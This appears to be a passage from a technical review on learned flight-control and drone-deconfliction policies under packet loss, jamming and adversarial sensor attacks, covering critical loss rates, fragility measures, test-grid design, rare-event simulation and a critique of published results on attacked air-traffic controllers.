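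Sending predicted commands avoids repeating an outdated correction but requires larger packets. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) describes a typical scheme in which each packet contains a sequence of planned commands. A buffer beside the motors releases one command per time step until a new packet replaces the remaining ones. If an outage outlasts the plan, the buffer keeps repeating the final command, as in hold-last-value control.

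Nagahara (2013), in *Sparsely-Packetized Predictive Control by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proves that a scheme of this type is stable if the number of consecutive losses never exceeds a fixed limit. The Gilbert-Elliott model does not limit consecutive losses. With a mean outage of 10 messages, 12% of outages would outlast a buffer of 20 commands.

The same choice arises when observations are lost. In deconfliction, the software can avoid most of the 450-metre error from the earlier example by moving the neighbour's last position forward at the last reported velocity. The remaining error comes only from changes in velocity. A neighbour that accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² for five seconds ends up 12.5 metres from the prediction.

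### The critical loss rate

Even the best prediction fails if an unstable system loses too many messages. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) located the threshold for a Kalman filter that receives each measurement independently with probability 1 − p. When a measurement is missing, the filter updates its estimate using only the model.

Take a system with a single unstable quantity whose error is a times as large after each step, with a above 1. (In the earlier sections, a stood for an action.) Let P be the variance of the estimation error and Q the variance that new disturbances add in one step. Without a measurement,

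P′ = a²P + Q

A measurement brings P back down to roughly the sensor's own variance or less. From there, n losses in a row multiply it by a²ⁿ, and the probability of n losses in a row is pⁿ. The expected variance therefore behaves like the series

1 + pa² + (pa²)² + (pa²)³ + …

which has a finite sum only if pa² is below 1. The critical loss rate is

p = 1/a²

The expected variance grows without limit at or above this rate and stays bounded otherwise. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with |a| = 1.25, which gives a critical loss rate of 0.64. Moving the loss rate slightly across that value changed the estimation error by about three orders of magnitude, though the paper's text and plot labels give different values for the exact rates used.

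If an aircraft has an instability of 3 per second, an uncorrected error grows as e³ᵗ and doubles about every 0.23 seconds. With a message every 0.02 seconds, a is e^0.06, or 1.062, and the critical loss rate is 0.89. With a message every 0.2 seconds, a is e^0.6, or 1.822, and the critical rate drops to 0.30, because each lost message leaves the error to grow uncorrected for ten times as long.

The same limit applies to lost commands. Schenato found that applying zero input and holding the last value can both stabilise such a system whenever p is below 1/a², if each uses its best gain. A designer who ignores loss would probably choose a different gain. With the gain that removes the whole error in one step, Schenato's equations for holding the last value give a much stricter condition, p < 1/(a + 2a²).

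| Message interval | a | Critical loss rate, best gain | Holding, with the one-step gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.062 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 s | 1.822 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

A gain that works perfectly on a complete data stream can therefore remove most of a controller's tolerance for packet loss. Similarly, in estimation, a filter that always gives new measurements the same weight tolerates less loss than one that recalculates the weight after each gap. In the example with a critical rate of 0.64, using the standard fixed weight lowers the limit to 0.55, according to the formula from Sinopoli and colleagues.

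Tactical deconfliction has no critical rate of this kind. A neighbour's position becomes more uncertain as its last message ages, but the uncertainty doesn't grow by a constant factor at each step. In effect a is 1, so the series has a finite sum for any p below 1. But a finite error can still exceed the required separation.

### Why the average is not enough

The figure of 0.89 suggests that a drone could lose almost nine messages in ten, but this relies on the losses being independent. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, analysed the bursty case. For a single unstable quantity, the condition is

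a²(1 − c) < 1

where c is again the probability that a link that is down comes back before the next message. The average loss rate does not appear in it. With messages every 0.02 seconds and an instability of 3 per second, the mean outage has to stay below about 8.8 messages, or 0.18 seconds. A link that loses 80% of its messages independently passes this test, because its outages last 5 messages on average. A link that loses only 2% fails if its outages average 10 messages, even though a new one begins only every ten seconds or so.

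Sending messages faster helps when losses are scattered, but not when a building blocks the drone's signal. As the message rate rises, the limit on the mean outage approaches one sixth of a second, no matter how many messages fit into that time.

The critical rate also depends on whether the designer averages the absolute error or the squared error, as *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out. Replacing a² with a in the same series gives a critical rate of 1/a for the absolute error, which is 0.94 and 0.55 for the two message intervals. Squaring gives more weight to rare, very long outages. A simulated aircraft could fly for hours above the critical rate for squared error without encountering such an outage.

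For flight safety, the probability of exceeding a fixed limit is usually more useful than either average. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) uses such a measure, the probability that the error variance stays below a chosen bound. Suppose a link loses 2% of its messages in outages that average 5 messages, which easily satisfies the condition from Wu and colleagues. An outage of 39 messages multiplies the error of the same aircraft by ten. About one outage in 4,800 lasts that long, so if an outage starts every five seconds, this happens about once in seven flight hours. Few operators would accept such a link in an inner loop, even though the expected variance is finite.

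### What the scalar result leaves out

An aircraft has many coupled states, and its sensors may not measure all of them directly. Sinopoli and colleagues could give only upper and lower bounds on the critical rate for such systems. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later computed the exact value under fairly mild conditions. *Estimation and Control over Lossy Networks* lists cases in which the simple formula, applied to the fastest-growing mode, remains exact, including systems whose measurements determine the full state at every step.

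Stability proofs for coupled systems can greatly understate how much packet loss a system tolerates. Wu and colleagues tried their conditions on a two-state system whose modes grow by 20% and 30% per step, with a 65% chance of recovery after each lost message. An earlier condition guaranteed stability up to an average loss of 5.8%. Their simpler condition raised this limit to 25.3%, and their stronger one still held when the link failed after nearly every delivered message, an average loss of about 61%. The guaranteed limit varied this much for the same system, so failing such a condition is weak evidence that a controller is unsafe.

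The best controller design also depends on whether the receiver acknowledges each command. *Foundations of control and estimation over lossy networks* (Schenato, 2007) shows that with acknowledgements, the designer can build the estimator and the controller separately, and the best controller is a linear function of the estimate. Without acknowledgements, the best controller is generally nonlinear, because the estimator has no record of which commands reached the motors.

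The basic theorem also assumes a correct linear model, Gaussian noise and losses that are independent of the aircraft's motion. But a steep bank can point an antenna away from the ground station, so messages may be lost during the manoeuvre that depends on them. Motors also have a maximum thrust. Once the aircraft tilts further than they can correct, a new message cannot help it recover, although the linear theory may still predict that it will.

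### Why a learned policy has no such guarantee

A Kalman filter takes account of which measurements are missing and uses its model to estimate the state until new ones arrive. A policy trained on complete data has no such model and no input that indicates missing measurements. It needs a full list of numbers at every step, and hold-last-value fills the gaps with the last values received, without marking them as old.

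In the hovering example, the eVTOL should stay at 30 metres. Suppose its height signal arrives by radio and stops for half a second while the aircraft climbs at 2 metres per second. The held height stays at 29 metres while the aircraft rises by a metre and the onboard sensors keep reporting a climb. Each of these numbers is ordinary, but a constant height together with a steady climb never occurred in training, so nothing in training constrained the network's output for that combination. The policy might still act sensibly, for instance if it relies mainly on vertical speed, but the critical loss rate does not guarantee this.

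The policy also lacks information it needs to act correctly. If the reading of 29 metres is new, the policy should add thrust. If the reading is half a second old and the policy has been adding thrust ever since, the aircraft may already be above 30 metres and need less thrust. A policy that sees only the reading has to respond the same way in both cases.

Lost messages turn an ordinary Markov decision process into a partially observed one, in which the policy observes only part of what determines the future. If each message contains the full state, the policy can recover everything relevant from the last message received, its age and the actions taken since. Giving the policy these inputs makes the task an ordinary Markov decision process again. A constant delay of d steps is the special case in which the age is always d.

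This repair is enough when losses are independent. It is also enough in the simplest Gilbert-Elliott model, where the latest success or failure reveals whether the link is up. In versions where a good link sometimes drops a message, a single loss could be isolated or the start of an outage, so the policy also needs the pattern of recent losses.

Storing the actions for a half-second outage adds 100 inputs, assuming four motor commands at 50 steps per second. A recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, can learn a more compact summary and can also handle noisy or incomplete observations. Message age alone is the smallest addition. It lets the policy become more cautious as data get older, but does not show where the aircraft has gone. Time stamps also let the policy use some of the information in late messages, which would otherwise count as lost.

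None of this helps unless training includes realistic gaps. A simulator that drops 10% of messages independently, as in the first table, would have to run for about seven simulated years to produce one outage of ten messages. Training in that simulator would therefore include many short gaps but almost certainly no long ones. Even with well-chosen gaps, training improves average reward but does not prove a limit on the error.

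### When an attacker times the loss

A jammer can choose when messages stop. Unlike a gradient attacker, it needs no access to the policy's network or inputs, only a strong enough transmitter. *Analysis of Stochastic Switched Systems with Application to Networked Control Under Jamming* (2017) presents a mathematical framework that can model random failures and jamming together.

Some stability results depend only on the long-run share of message exchanges that fail. The proof in *Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses* (2016) uses a quantity V that measures how far the system is from its target. Each exchange multiplies V by at most a fixed factor, which is larger when the exchange fails. If success halves V and failure raises it by a quarter, V shrinks in the long run as long as fewer than about 76% of exchanges fail, whether the failures are random or malicious.

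A low long-run rate of packet loss does little to protect an aircraft near the ground. A jammer who is inactive for an hour and then blocks every message for two seconds barely changes the overall share of lost messages, but an instability with a growth rate of 3 per second multiplies an uncorrected error by about 400 in those two seconds. A fixed number of blocked messages is usually most dangerous when they are consecutive. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for the worst-case growth bound of one class of controllers in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*.

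### Corruption and loss together

An aircraft may receive corrupted messages and lose others on the same flight. The following calculation is illustrative and not based on an experiment. It assumes that each message contains the whole observation and that the link loses each message independently with probability p. An attacker corrupts a share q of the messages without knowing which will arrive. The receiver cannot detect the corruption and uses hold-last-value.

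Out of N messages, N(1 − p) arrive, and qN(1 − p) of these are corrupted. Each stays in use until the next arrival, which takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average. The number of control steps that use corrupted data is therefore

qN(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = qN

The share of corrupted steps is q at any loss rate, but higher loss groups them into longer, less frequent runs. With q at 5%, 50 messages per second and no loss, 2.5 corrupted messages arrive each second and each affects one step of 0.02 seconds. With 80% loss, on average, one arrives every two seconds and remains in use for 0.1 seconds.

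Whether this grouping does harm depends on the attack and the aircraft. If each corrupted step changes the aircraft's speed by the same small amount in the same direction, the total change over a long flight is the same with or without loss, ignoring feedback. If the direction varies randomly between corrupted messages, changes that would have partly cancelled now come in runs in the same direction. At loss rate p, this multiplies the variance of the total change by (1 + p)/(1 − p). At 80% loss the factor is 9, so the typical deviation triples.

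An unstable aircraft amplifies each run as well. A constant wrong command adds a push at every step while the earlier pushes grow, and after n steps the error is

1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹

times the first push. With a at 1.062, this comes to 5.7 after 5 steps and 37.5 after 20. Its expected square is finite only if p is below 1/a², so the critical loss rate limits the damage from a single corrupted message too.

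Bursty loss makes the time each message stays in use more variable. At 10% loss, a message that arrives stays in use for 1.1 steps on average in either model. But if outages average 10 messages, the last message to arrive before an outage stays in use for 11 steps on average, and it may be corrupted.

Even a perfect detector, which discards every corrupted message and no good ones, raises the effective loss rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With p at 25% and q at 10%, the rate rises from 25% to 32.5%, which is above the critical value of 30% for the aircraft that receives a message every 0.2 seconds.

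The calculation fails if the attacker controls both the corruption and the packet loss. At 50 messages per second, an attacker could corrupt one message and jam the next 49. This alters only 2% of the messages, but under hold-last-value the policy acts on false data for the whole second.

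## How fragility is defined and measured

A test at one value of ε and one packet loss rate measures performance at a single point on a curve. Two policies can perform equally well at that point but very differently when the attack is slightly stronger or the outages slightly longer. Fragility refers to that difference. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a policy that looks safe by one measure can look dangerous by another.

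### The shape of the response

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, tie fragility to variability. A fragile object suffers when conditions vary more, an antifragile one benefits, and a robust one is largely unaffected. Their standard example is a coffee cup, which survives a hundred small knocks more easily than one knock a hundred times as hard. If Π(z) is the effect of a stress z, with harm as a negative number, then

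Π(nz) < n Π(z)

for any n above 1, up to the stress that breaks the cup. Harm grows faster than stress, so a graph of performance against stress bends downwards. Taleb and Douady argue that anything still in one piece must respond this way, because small shocks are so common that proportional harm would have destroyed it already. A working flight policy meets small sensor errors at every step, so it probably has a similar curve.

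The table gives the share of return that three invented policies lose as ε grows.

| ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Policy B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% | 6% |
| Policy C | 0% | 9% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 9.4% |

Policy B has the lowest average loss but is the fragile one. It loses 2% at a constant ε of 0.03 and 14% when ε alternates between 0.02 and 0.04, although the average stress is the same. Policy A loses 12% in both cases.

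Policy C is not antifragile, although its curve has the antifragile shape around ε = 0.03, where it loses slightly less when the stress varies (12.5% instead of 13%). C does worse under every attack than with none, and its curve flattens only because most of the damage has already happened. Every policy's curve flattens eventually, because a collision probability cannot exceed 100%. Taleb and Douady apply their inequality only below the breaking point, and they require an antifragile system to have no fragility on the loss side. A tester who starts at too high an ε and looks only at curvature could mistake a badly damaged policy for an antifragile one.

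Their formal definition concerns the worst outcomes. It takes a reference value Ω and a danger threshold K below it. The quantity s⁻ is the average shortfall below Ω, counting better outcomes as zero, and ξ is the part of that average that comes from outcomes below K. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows with s⁻:

V = Δξ / Δs⁻

Suppose the closest distance between two aircraft averages 500 metres and the required separation is 250 metres. If the distances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 metres, about 0.09% of encounters are conflicts. If the standard deviation rises to 100 metres, about 0.6% are conflicts, roughly seven times as many, although the average distance is unchanged. V is 0.19 between standard deviations of 80 and 100 metres but only 0.03 between 60 and 80 metres, so a test in calm conditions would understate the danger in rough ones.

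Taleb and Douady add that systems built to withstand a set level of stress, such as bridges and aeroplanes, are especially fragile to errors in estimating that stress. The same concern applies to a policy hardened up to a chosen ε.

### Whether "antifragile" policies gain from stress

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing for antifragile AI safety, defines an antifragile system as one that learns from near-failures and becomes stronger than before. This is a more demanding standard than robustness, which only requires a system to stay stable under disturbance. To test whether a flight policy is antifragile, a researcher could train one copy under attack and another for just as long without attacks, then compare them in the same conditions. If the first copy flies better only under attack, the result is ordinary robust training. Better flight without an attack as well would be stronger evidence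 of antifragility.

Work on drone deconfliction sets a lower bar. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, describe antifragile systems as ones that improve under adversity. Their formal definition, however, uses a "forgetting value", f, which measures how much an attack disturbs a policy's value predictions. For attack strengths ε₁ < ε₂ < … it requires

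|f(εₖ₊₁) − f(εₖ)| ≤ δ

and a lower f than that of a policy that does not adapt. This lets the forgetting value rise at every level. With δ = 10, a policy whose value climbs from 20 to 60 in four equal steps qualifies if the comparison policy is worse. A policy whose value drops from 60 to 20 in one step does not, because the change exceeds δ. The paper also assumes that reward never increases with attack strength, which rules out a gain from stress at the outset. The current version by Panda and colleagues has dropped "antifragile" from the title in favour of "curriculum-adapted robust", a more accurate description.

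*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) uses improvement over time as its criterion for antifragility. Its software holds several robust policies and learns during an attack which one the attack disturbs least. A theorem states that, under a constant or slowly changing attack, the expected reward keeps rising at a rate whose long-run limit is above zero. This cannot be literally true, because the reward would grow forever, while the software can never do better than its best policy. More plausibly, the reward rises while the software learns and then levels off. Even that rise is a recovery from the attack's damage, and the proof does not show that an attacked drone outperforms an unattacked one.

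Definitions are similarly loose outside aviation. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024) reports that a learned controller for road traffic performed 27.6% and 41.9% better than an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller under the largest disruptions to demand and road capacity. However, a controller can outperform another under disruption and still do worse than it would without disruption. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating language models, stays closer to Taleb and Douady by measuring whether varied stress gives a better average result than constant stress. It presents this measure as a way to detect useful stress and leaves using it to improve behaviour to future work.

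Altun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing fragility of the advanced air mobility system and exploring antifragile networks*, apply the concepts of fragility and antifragility to a whole traffic network. They model flights between possible landing sites in Northern California as queues, so a delay at one site can spread to later flights. They then remove selected sites and routes to measure the network's fragility, and study whether cancelling flights could make it antifragile and what the drawbacks would be. Cancellations free landing slots, so the remaining flights might run more punctually than before the disruption. Whether the network has gained overall depends on the penalty for the passengers left behind. The study concerns scheduling, so it provides no evidence about deconfliction policies or inner loops.

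### What each measure hides

In *Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks* (2023), Panda and Guo assess drone deconfliction under attacks and packet loss by counting conflicts and collisions and measuring fuel consumption. Several measures are necessary because each misses some effects.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Near misses; aircraft that never reach their destination |
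| Conflict rate | How close the aircraft came and for how long |
| Near mid-air collision rate | Whether the fixed distances suit the aircraft |
| Mission success | Conflicts or collisions that do not end the simulated flight |
| Steps or fuel | Flights that ended early; shortcuts close to traffic |
| Return | Which part of the reward changed |
| Time to failure | Flights still under way when the test ended |
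| Slope of the degradation curve | A collapse between or beyond the tested levels |
| Area under that curve | Where on the curve the losses occur |
| Forgetting value | Whether the aircraft flew safely |

A policy that hovers at its starting point until time runs out may never collide, especially if other aircraft steer around it, but it completes no missions. Mission success is also an incomplete measure. Panda and colleagues count a flight as successful if it arrives within 500 steps, and they warn that this does not measure collisions. A clearer report would sort each flight into one of four outcomes: arrival without a conflict, arrival after a conflict, collision, or running out of time.

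Conflicts are much more frequent than collisions, so the same number of flights yields more data. Near mid-air collisions fall between the two in frequency. Collision-avoidance studies usually define them as two aircraft being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Those distances suit crewed aircraft, but two small delivery drones can pass well inside them without touching.

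In one attack that Panda and colleagues simulate, GNSS spoofing shifts the drone's reported position away from the nearest obstacle by up to 8 metres. The obstacle then appears further away than it is, which makes the policy more likely to fly close to it. A closer pass often shortens the route, so a low step count may mean that the attack is working.

Another measure in the paper is the smallest perceived clearance minus the smallest true clearance. It measures how badly the drone was deceived, not how much danger it was in. A drone that passes 2 metres from an obstacle but perceives 3 metres scores 1. A drone that passes at 40 metres but perceives 48 scores 8, a worse score, even though it was much safer.

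Return depends on the exact reward formula. In the formula printed by Panda and colleagues, the collision term is the negative of the drone's distance from the obstacle's centre divided by the obstacle's radius. It is −1 at the edge and 0 at the centre, so the penalty shrinks as the drone goes deeper, though the simulation code may differ from the printed formula. A separate term subtracts about 1 per step when the drone is as far from its goal as the obstacle is. Without the penalty for entering the surrounding threat zone, a detour of three extra steps can therefore lower the return more than two steps inside the obstacle would.

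Estimates of mean time to failure should account for the flights that never fail. Suppose 10 of 100 aircraft fail after an average of 60 seconds, and the other 90 are still flying when the test ends at 200 seconds. Averaging only the failures gives 60 seconds, which ignores the 90 aircraft that kept flying. Dividing the total flight time of all 100 aircraft by the number of failures gives 1,860 seconds, which is the better estimate if the risk of failure is constant over time.

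Ranking policies by slope or area can also favour the wrong one. In the first table, the area under Policy B's loss curve is half that under Policy A's, and a test that stopped at ε = 0.03 would make B look almost invulnerable. B's collapse shows up in the largest loss between neighbouring levels, which is 26 percentage points for B and 4 for A.

The forgetting value is the furthest removed from flight. It starts from the temporal-difference (TD) error,

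r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which compares the critic's prediction with the reward that followed plus the next prediction. Panda and colleagues collect these errors for an ordinary DDPG policy without an attack and for the tested policy under attack. The forgetting value is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions. For samples of equal size, this means sorting both lists and averaging the absolute differences between entries of the same rank. Errors of 0, 1 and 2 without an attack and 1, 2 and 6 under attack give (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.

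The forgetting value describes the critic, not the actor that flies the aircraft. In their implementation, Panda and colleagues square and normalise the errors before calculating it, so overestimates and underestimates cannot be told apart. Their training method also directly minimises the distance between error distributions, with no additional loss to keep the critic's predictions accurate. A low forgetting value after such training therefore mainly shows that the optimisation worked, and is weak evidence that the aircraft keeps its separation from others.

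The first version of the paper also claims to prove that the forgetting value of a fixed policy always rises with ε. But the proof only shows that an upper bound on this value rises with ε, and the value can fall while the bound rises. The team therefore observed the steady increase in simulation but did not prove it.

### A test grid

A useful test varies attacks and packet loss together, because a policy might cope with each alone and fail under both. One possible grid for a deconfliction policy looks like this:

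| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | None, or four types at ε = 0.05, 0.2, 1 and 3 standard deviations | 17 |
| Packet loss | None, or p = 2%, 10% and 30%, each with independent losses, 1-second outages and 5-second outages | 10 |
| Traffic | 2, 5 or 10 other aircraft nearby | 3 |

The four attack types could be random noise, PGD, a trained adversary and a constant position offset. The full test then has 510 combinations of conditions. With ten separately trained policies and 50 flights for each policy in each combination, it takes 255,000 flights. An inner-loop test would need outages of well under a second.

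The attack strength ε is hard to interpret without its units. Panda and colleagues normalise the observations and test ε from 1 to 5, so the strongest attack can shift every input by five standard deviations. A report should also give the equivalent in metres and metres per second. The tested values should extend past the strongest attack used in training, to find where performance collapses. Panda and colleagues instead kept the version of their policy adapted up to ε = 4 and tested generalisation only up to that level, on the grounds that they had no guarantee beyond it.

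They chose that version after examining three checkpoints in the deconfliction task. Choosing and scoring a policy on the same flights inflates its score, so the final score should come from new scenarios. With 95% confidence intervals for 510 combinations, about 25 intervals will miss the true value by chance, so the grid's worst results also need to be rerun with new random numbers.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack after seeing the finished defence. Panda and colleagues generate their training perturbations from the gradients of an ordinary DDPG policy, which may miss weaknesses specific to the adapted policy. Their obstacle-luring attack changes with the drone's position but is not designed to find those weaknesses either. A stricter test would recompute the gradients on the finished policy and train a new adversary against both that policy and any filter that rejects suspicious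 messages.

Test flights can easily miss long outages. At 2% loss with an average outage of 5 seconds, a new outage begins about every 250 seconds, so many two-minute flights will contain none. Testers should therefore trigger an outage just before the closest approach in some flights, and report those flights separately so that they don't distort the average.

Training seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and its training experience, answer a different question from test flights. A thousand flights with one network show how reliable that network is. They say little about whether the training method would produce another good one. If flights by the same network tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.1, then 50 flights from each of ten networks carry about as much information about the method as 85 independent flights:

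500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 85

### How many flights are enough

If the true collision rate is r, the chance of seeing no collision in n independent flights is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If no collisions occur in 100 flights, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. A single collision in those 100 flights raises that limit to 4.7%. If none occur in 500 flights, the limit is about 0.6%. Panda and colleagues test over 100 episodes, which is enough to establish a large difference in mission success but far too few to show that collisions are rare.

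Comparing two good policies takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 1% and 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 4,700 flights with each policy.

Aviation safety targets are usually rates per flight hour. If each of the 500 collision-free flights lasts two minutes, they total less than 17 hours, and the data are consistent with a rate of up to 0.18 collisions per hour. For the most serious failures, aviation engineers often work to a target of one per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone, with the same confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

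The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining changes the policy, so hours flown with the old one no longer count directly as evidence about the new one. Denser traffic or a new source of interference also weakens the evidence.

### Simulating rare failures

In ordinary simulation, nearly all flights are uneventful. Estimating a failure probability to within about 10% (one standard error) takes roughly 100 failures, which means 100 million flights if one in a million fails. Rare-event methods make failures more frequent in the simulator, then correct the estimate to account for the change.

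Importance sampling changes the probabilities of the random events. Suppose a failure requires ten consecutive lost messages and the link loses each message independently with probability 10%. The next ten messages all fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the simulator drops 60% of messages instead, this happens in about 0.6% of runs. Each such run then gets a weight of

(0.1/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 1.65 × 10⁻⁸

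and the weighted average recovers the original probability. An estimate with a 10% standard error takes about 16,000 runs, compared with a trillion in ordinary simulation.

The estimate depends on the assumption that each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost. On a bursty link with the same average loss and outages averaging ten messages, the probability of losing the next ten messages is 3.9%, nearly 400 million times higher. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. If the altered probabilities are chosen poorly, a few runs with enormous weights can also dominate the estimate.

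Splitting keeps the original probabilities and copies the runs that come closer to failure. The simulator might run flights until some pass within 1,000 metres of another aircraft, save those moments, and restart from them many times with new random gusts and message losses. It then repeats this at 500 metres, 250 metres and so on down to a collision. If there are six levels and one run in ten at each stage reaches the next level, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate in the ideal case. Ordinary simulation would need 18.5 million flights for the same precision.

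For splitting to work, the simulator must save everything that affects the future, including the policy's memory, the buffer of old messages and the attacker's state. It must also add randomness after each restart so that the copies don't all repeat the same flight. The levels must reflect how close a run is to the failures that matter. If a sudden navigation error can turn two well-separated aircraft towards each other, runs selected for small separation may miss most of those failures, which would make the estimate too low.

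Neither method estimates how likely a deliberate attack is. Engineers can measure how often gusts and equipment faults occur, but an attacker can wait for dense traffic, copy a method that worked elsewhere or stop after one attempt. Rare-event simulation can estimate how often a policy fails under a specified attack. Converting that into failures per flight hour requires a separate estimate of how often such attacks will occur, and past flights may be a poor guide to that.

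## Simulated air traffic under attack and data loss

Most of the evidence on attacked flight policies comes from simulated traffic, in which the policy chooses speeds or headings and the software moves each aircraft accordingly. These simulators model collisions between aircraft but not an aircraft tipping over, so the evidence concerns tactical deconfliction.

### One learned aircraft among fixed routes

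Wang and colleagues describe their 2022 work as the first on the adversarial vulnerability of learned air traffic controllers. They simulate a two-dimensional airspace in which one aircraft, controlled by a learned policy, starts in a corner and has to reach a random target. Between 3 and 25 other aircraft cross the area, each keeping a fixed heading and speed regardless of what the first aircraft does. At every step, the policy can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and turn left, turn right or hold its heading, which gives nine combined actions. A flight ends when the aircraft reaches the target, collides or has flown for 1,000 steps.

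The policy receives 20 numbers. Twelve are the positions and velocities of the three nearest aircraft, and the rest describe its own motion and the target's position. Two networks process these numbers. The goal network learns from a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a tiny penalty for each step. The safety network learns from penalties of 1 for a collision and 0.5 for a conflict. The policy discards every action whose safety value is below the average for the nine actions, then takes the remaining action with the highest sum of goal and safety values.

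The cut-off is an average, not a fixed level, so the policy rejects some actions even when the sky is almost empty, and it still accepts the least dangerous actions when all nine are dangerous.

The team compared this design, SafeDQN, with a plain deep Q-network (DQN) that learns from one combined reward. They trained two versions of each. One receives data on all surrounding aircraft and trains with a fixed number of routes. The other, marked X, receives data on only the three nearest aircraft and trains with a varying number of routes. All the policies flew the same 1,000 test cases, 500 with five routes and 500 with ten. The collision rate counts near mid-air collisions.

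| Policy | Collision rate, 5 routes | Collision rate, 10 routes | Out of time, 10 routes | Average steps, 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 203 |
| DQN-X | 7.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 217 |
| SafeDQN | 3.0% | 11.8% | 3.8% | 325 |
| SafeDQN-X | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 316 |

With ten routes, the safety network and the X version each lowered the collision rate from 15.0% to 11.8% when used alone, a difference of 16 flights in 500 that chance could explain. Together they lowered it to 2.0%, or 10 flights. That drop is much larger than chance in the test cases would explain, though a lucky training run could account for some of it. With five routes, DQN-X had more collisions than DQN, so there is little evidence that nearest-neighbour data help a plain network. The X version also changes both the inputs and the training traffic, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

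The safer policy was slower. SafeDQN-X took 56% more steps than the plain network, and 1.8% of its flights ran out of time.

The paper also reports a conflict rate, 1.02% for SafeDQN-X and 5.52% for DQN with ten routes, without defining its denominator. It can hardly be the share of flights with a conflict, because aircraft lose separation before they collide, yet the conflict rate is lower than the collision rate in every case. The number of conflict penalties per step, calculated from the average scores and the reward formula, is about a quarter of the reported rate for all eight combinations of policy and traffic. The conflict rate therefore probably measures time spent in conflict, though the factor of four remains unexplained.

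### Attacks on the goal and on safety

Wang and colleagues used FGSM, the single gradient step described above, to attack either the goal network or the safety network in simulations with ten routes. Attacking the safety network raised collisions and conflicts but hardly changed the flight time. Attacking the goal network lengthened the flights, as intended, but also significantly raised collisions and conflicts.

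The paper attributes these extra collisions to exposure, since an aircraft that takes longer to reach its target spends longer among other aircraft. Exposure probably explains part of the rise, but if the risk per step stayed constant, it could only increase the collision rate from 2.0% over 316 steps to about 6% over the maximum of 1,000 steps. Any rise beyond that would mean the attack also made each step more dangerous.

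This could happen because both networks receive the false observation, which the attacker computes from the goal network. The safety network then rates the nine actions for a traffic situation that does not exist, and may allow a dangerous action or reject the one that avoids a collision. Dividing collisions by total flight time would help to separate the two explanations, as would an experiment that gives the false observation only to the goal network.

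Other tests varied how often the attacker intervenes, with ε fixed at 0.03. When the attacked steps were chosen at random, attacks on the goal network made flights significantly longer only if they covered more than half of the steps. The timed attack waits for moments when the choice of action seems to matter. It converts the nine Q values into shares that add up to 1, subtracts the smallest share from the largest, and attacks when the difference exceeds a threshold. Attacking 25% of steps this way caused as many collisions as attacking every step. Attacking 10% was enough to match the effect of attacking every step on conflicts, flight time and the number of flights that ran out of time.

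A monitor that looks for constant interference could therefore miss an attack that does the full damage. But to apply the rule, the attacker needs the victim's Q values at every step, which requires the victim's network or a good copy of it, along with the victim's current inputs.

The size of the attack is harder to judge because the paper does not state the units of ε. If the software scales positions to the width of the airspace, an ε of 0.03 would be 300 metres in an area 10 kilometres across, which would be a large navigation error. In other units, it could be negligible.

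### Why the best policy was the most exposed

When Wang and colleagues ran timed attacks on all four policies, only SafeDQN-X performed significantly worse as the attacks became more frequent. They attribute this to the attack's use of the victim's own estimates. SafeDQN-X estimates danger well, so the attacker can tell when to strike and which change will make a dangerous action look safe. SafeDQN also has a safety network, but its estimates are poorer, so the attacker times its strikes badly. DQN and DQN-X combine safety and progress towards the target in one value, so the attacker cannot aim at safety alone.

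The network's safety estimates were good only in a relative sense. The safety reward is never positive, so a state's true safety value cannot be positive either. Yet the network gave a value of 0.1352 to a state that the paper presents as safe and −0.0013 to a dangerous one. The order is right, but the value for the safe state is too high by more than a quarter of the penalty for a conflict. An attacker may need only the right order to choose when to attack.

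SafeDQN-X's low initial collision rate may also have contributed. It started at 2.0%, while the others started at 11.8% or 15.0%, so its rate had more room to rise. A policy can have the largest increase under attack and still collide less often than the others, and an operator would care about both the increase and the final rate.

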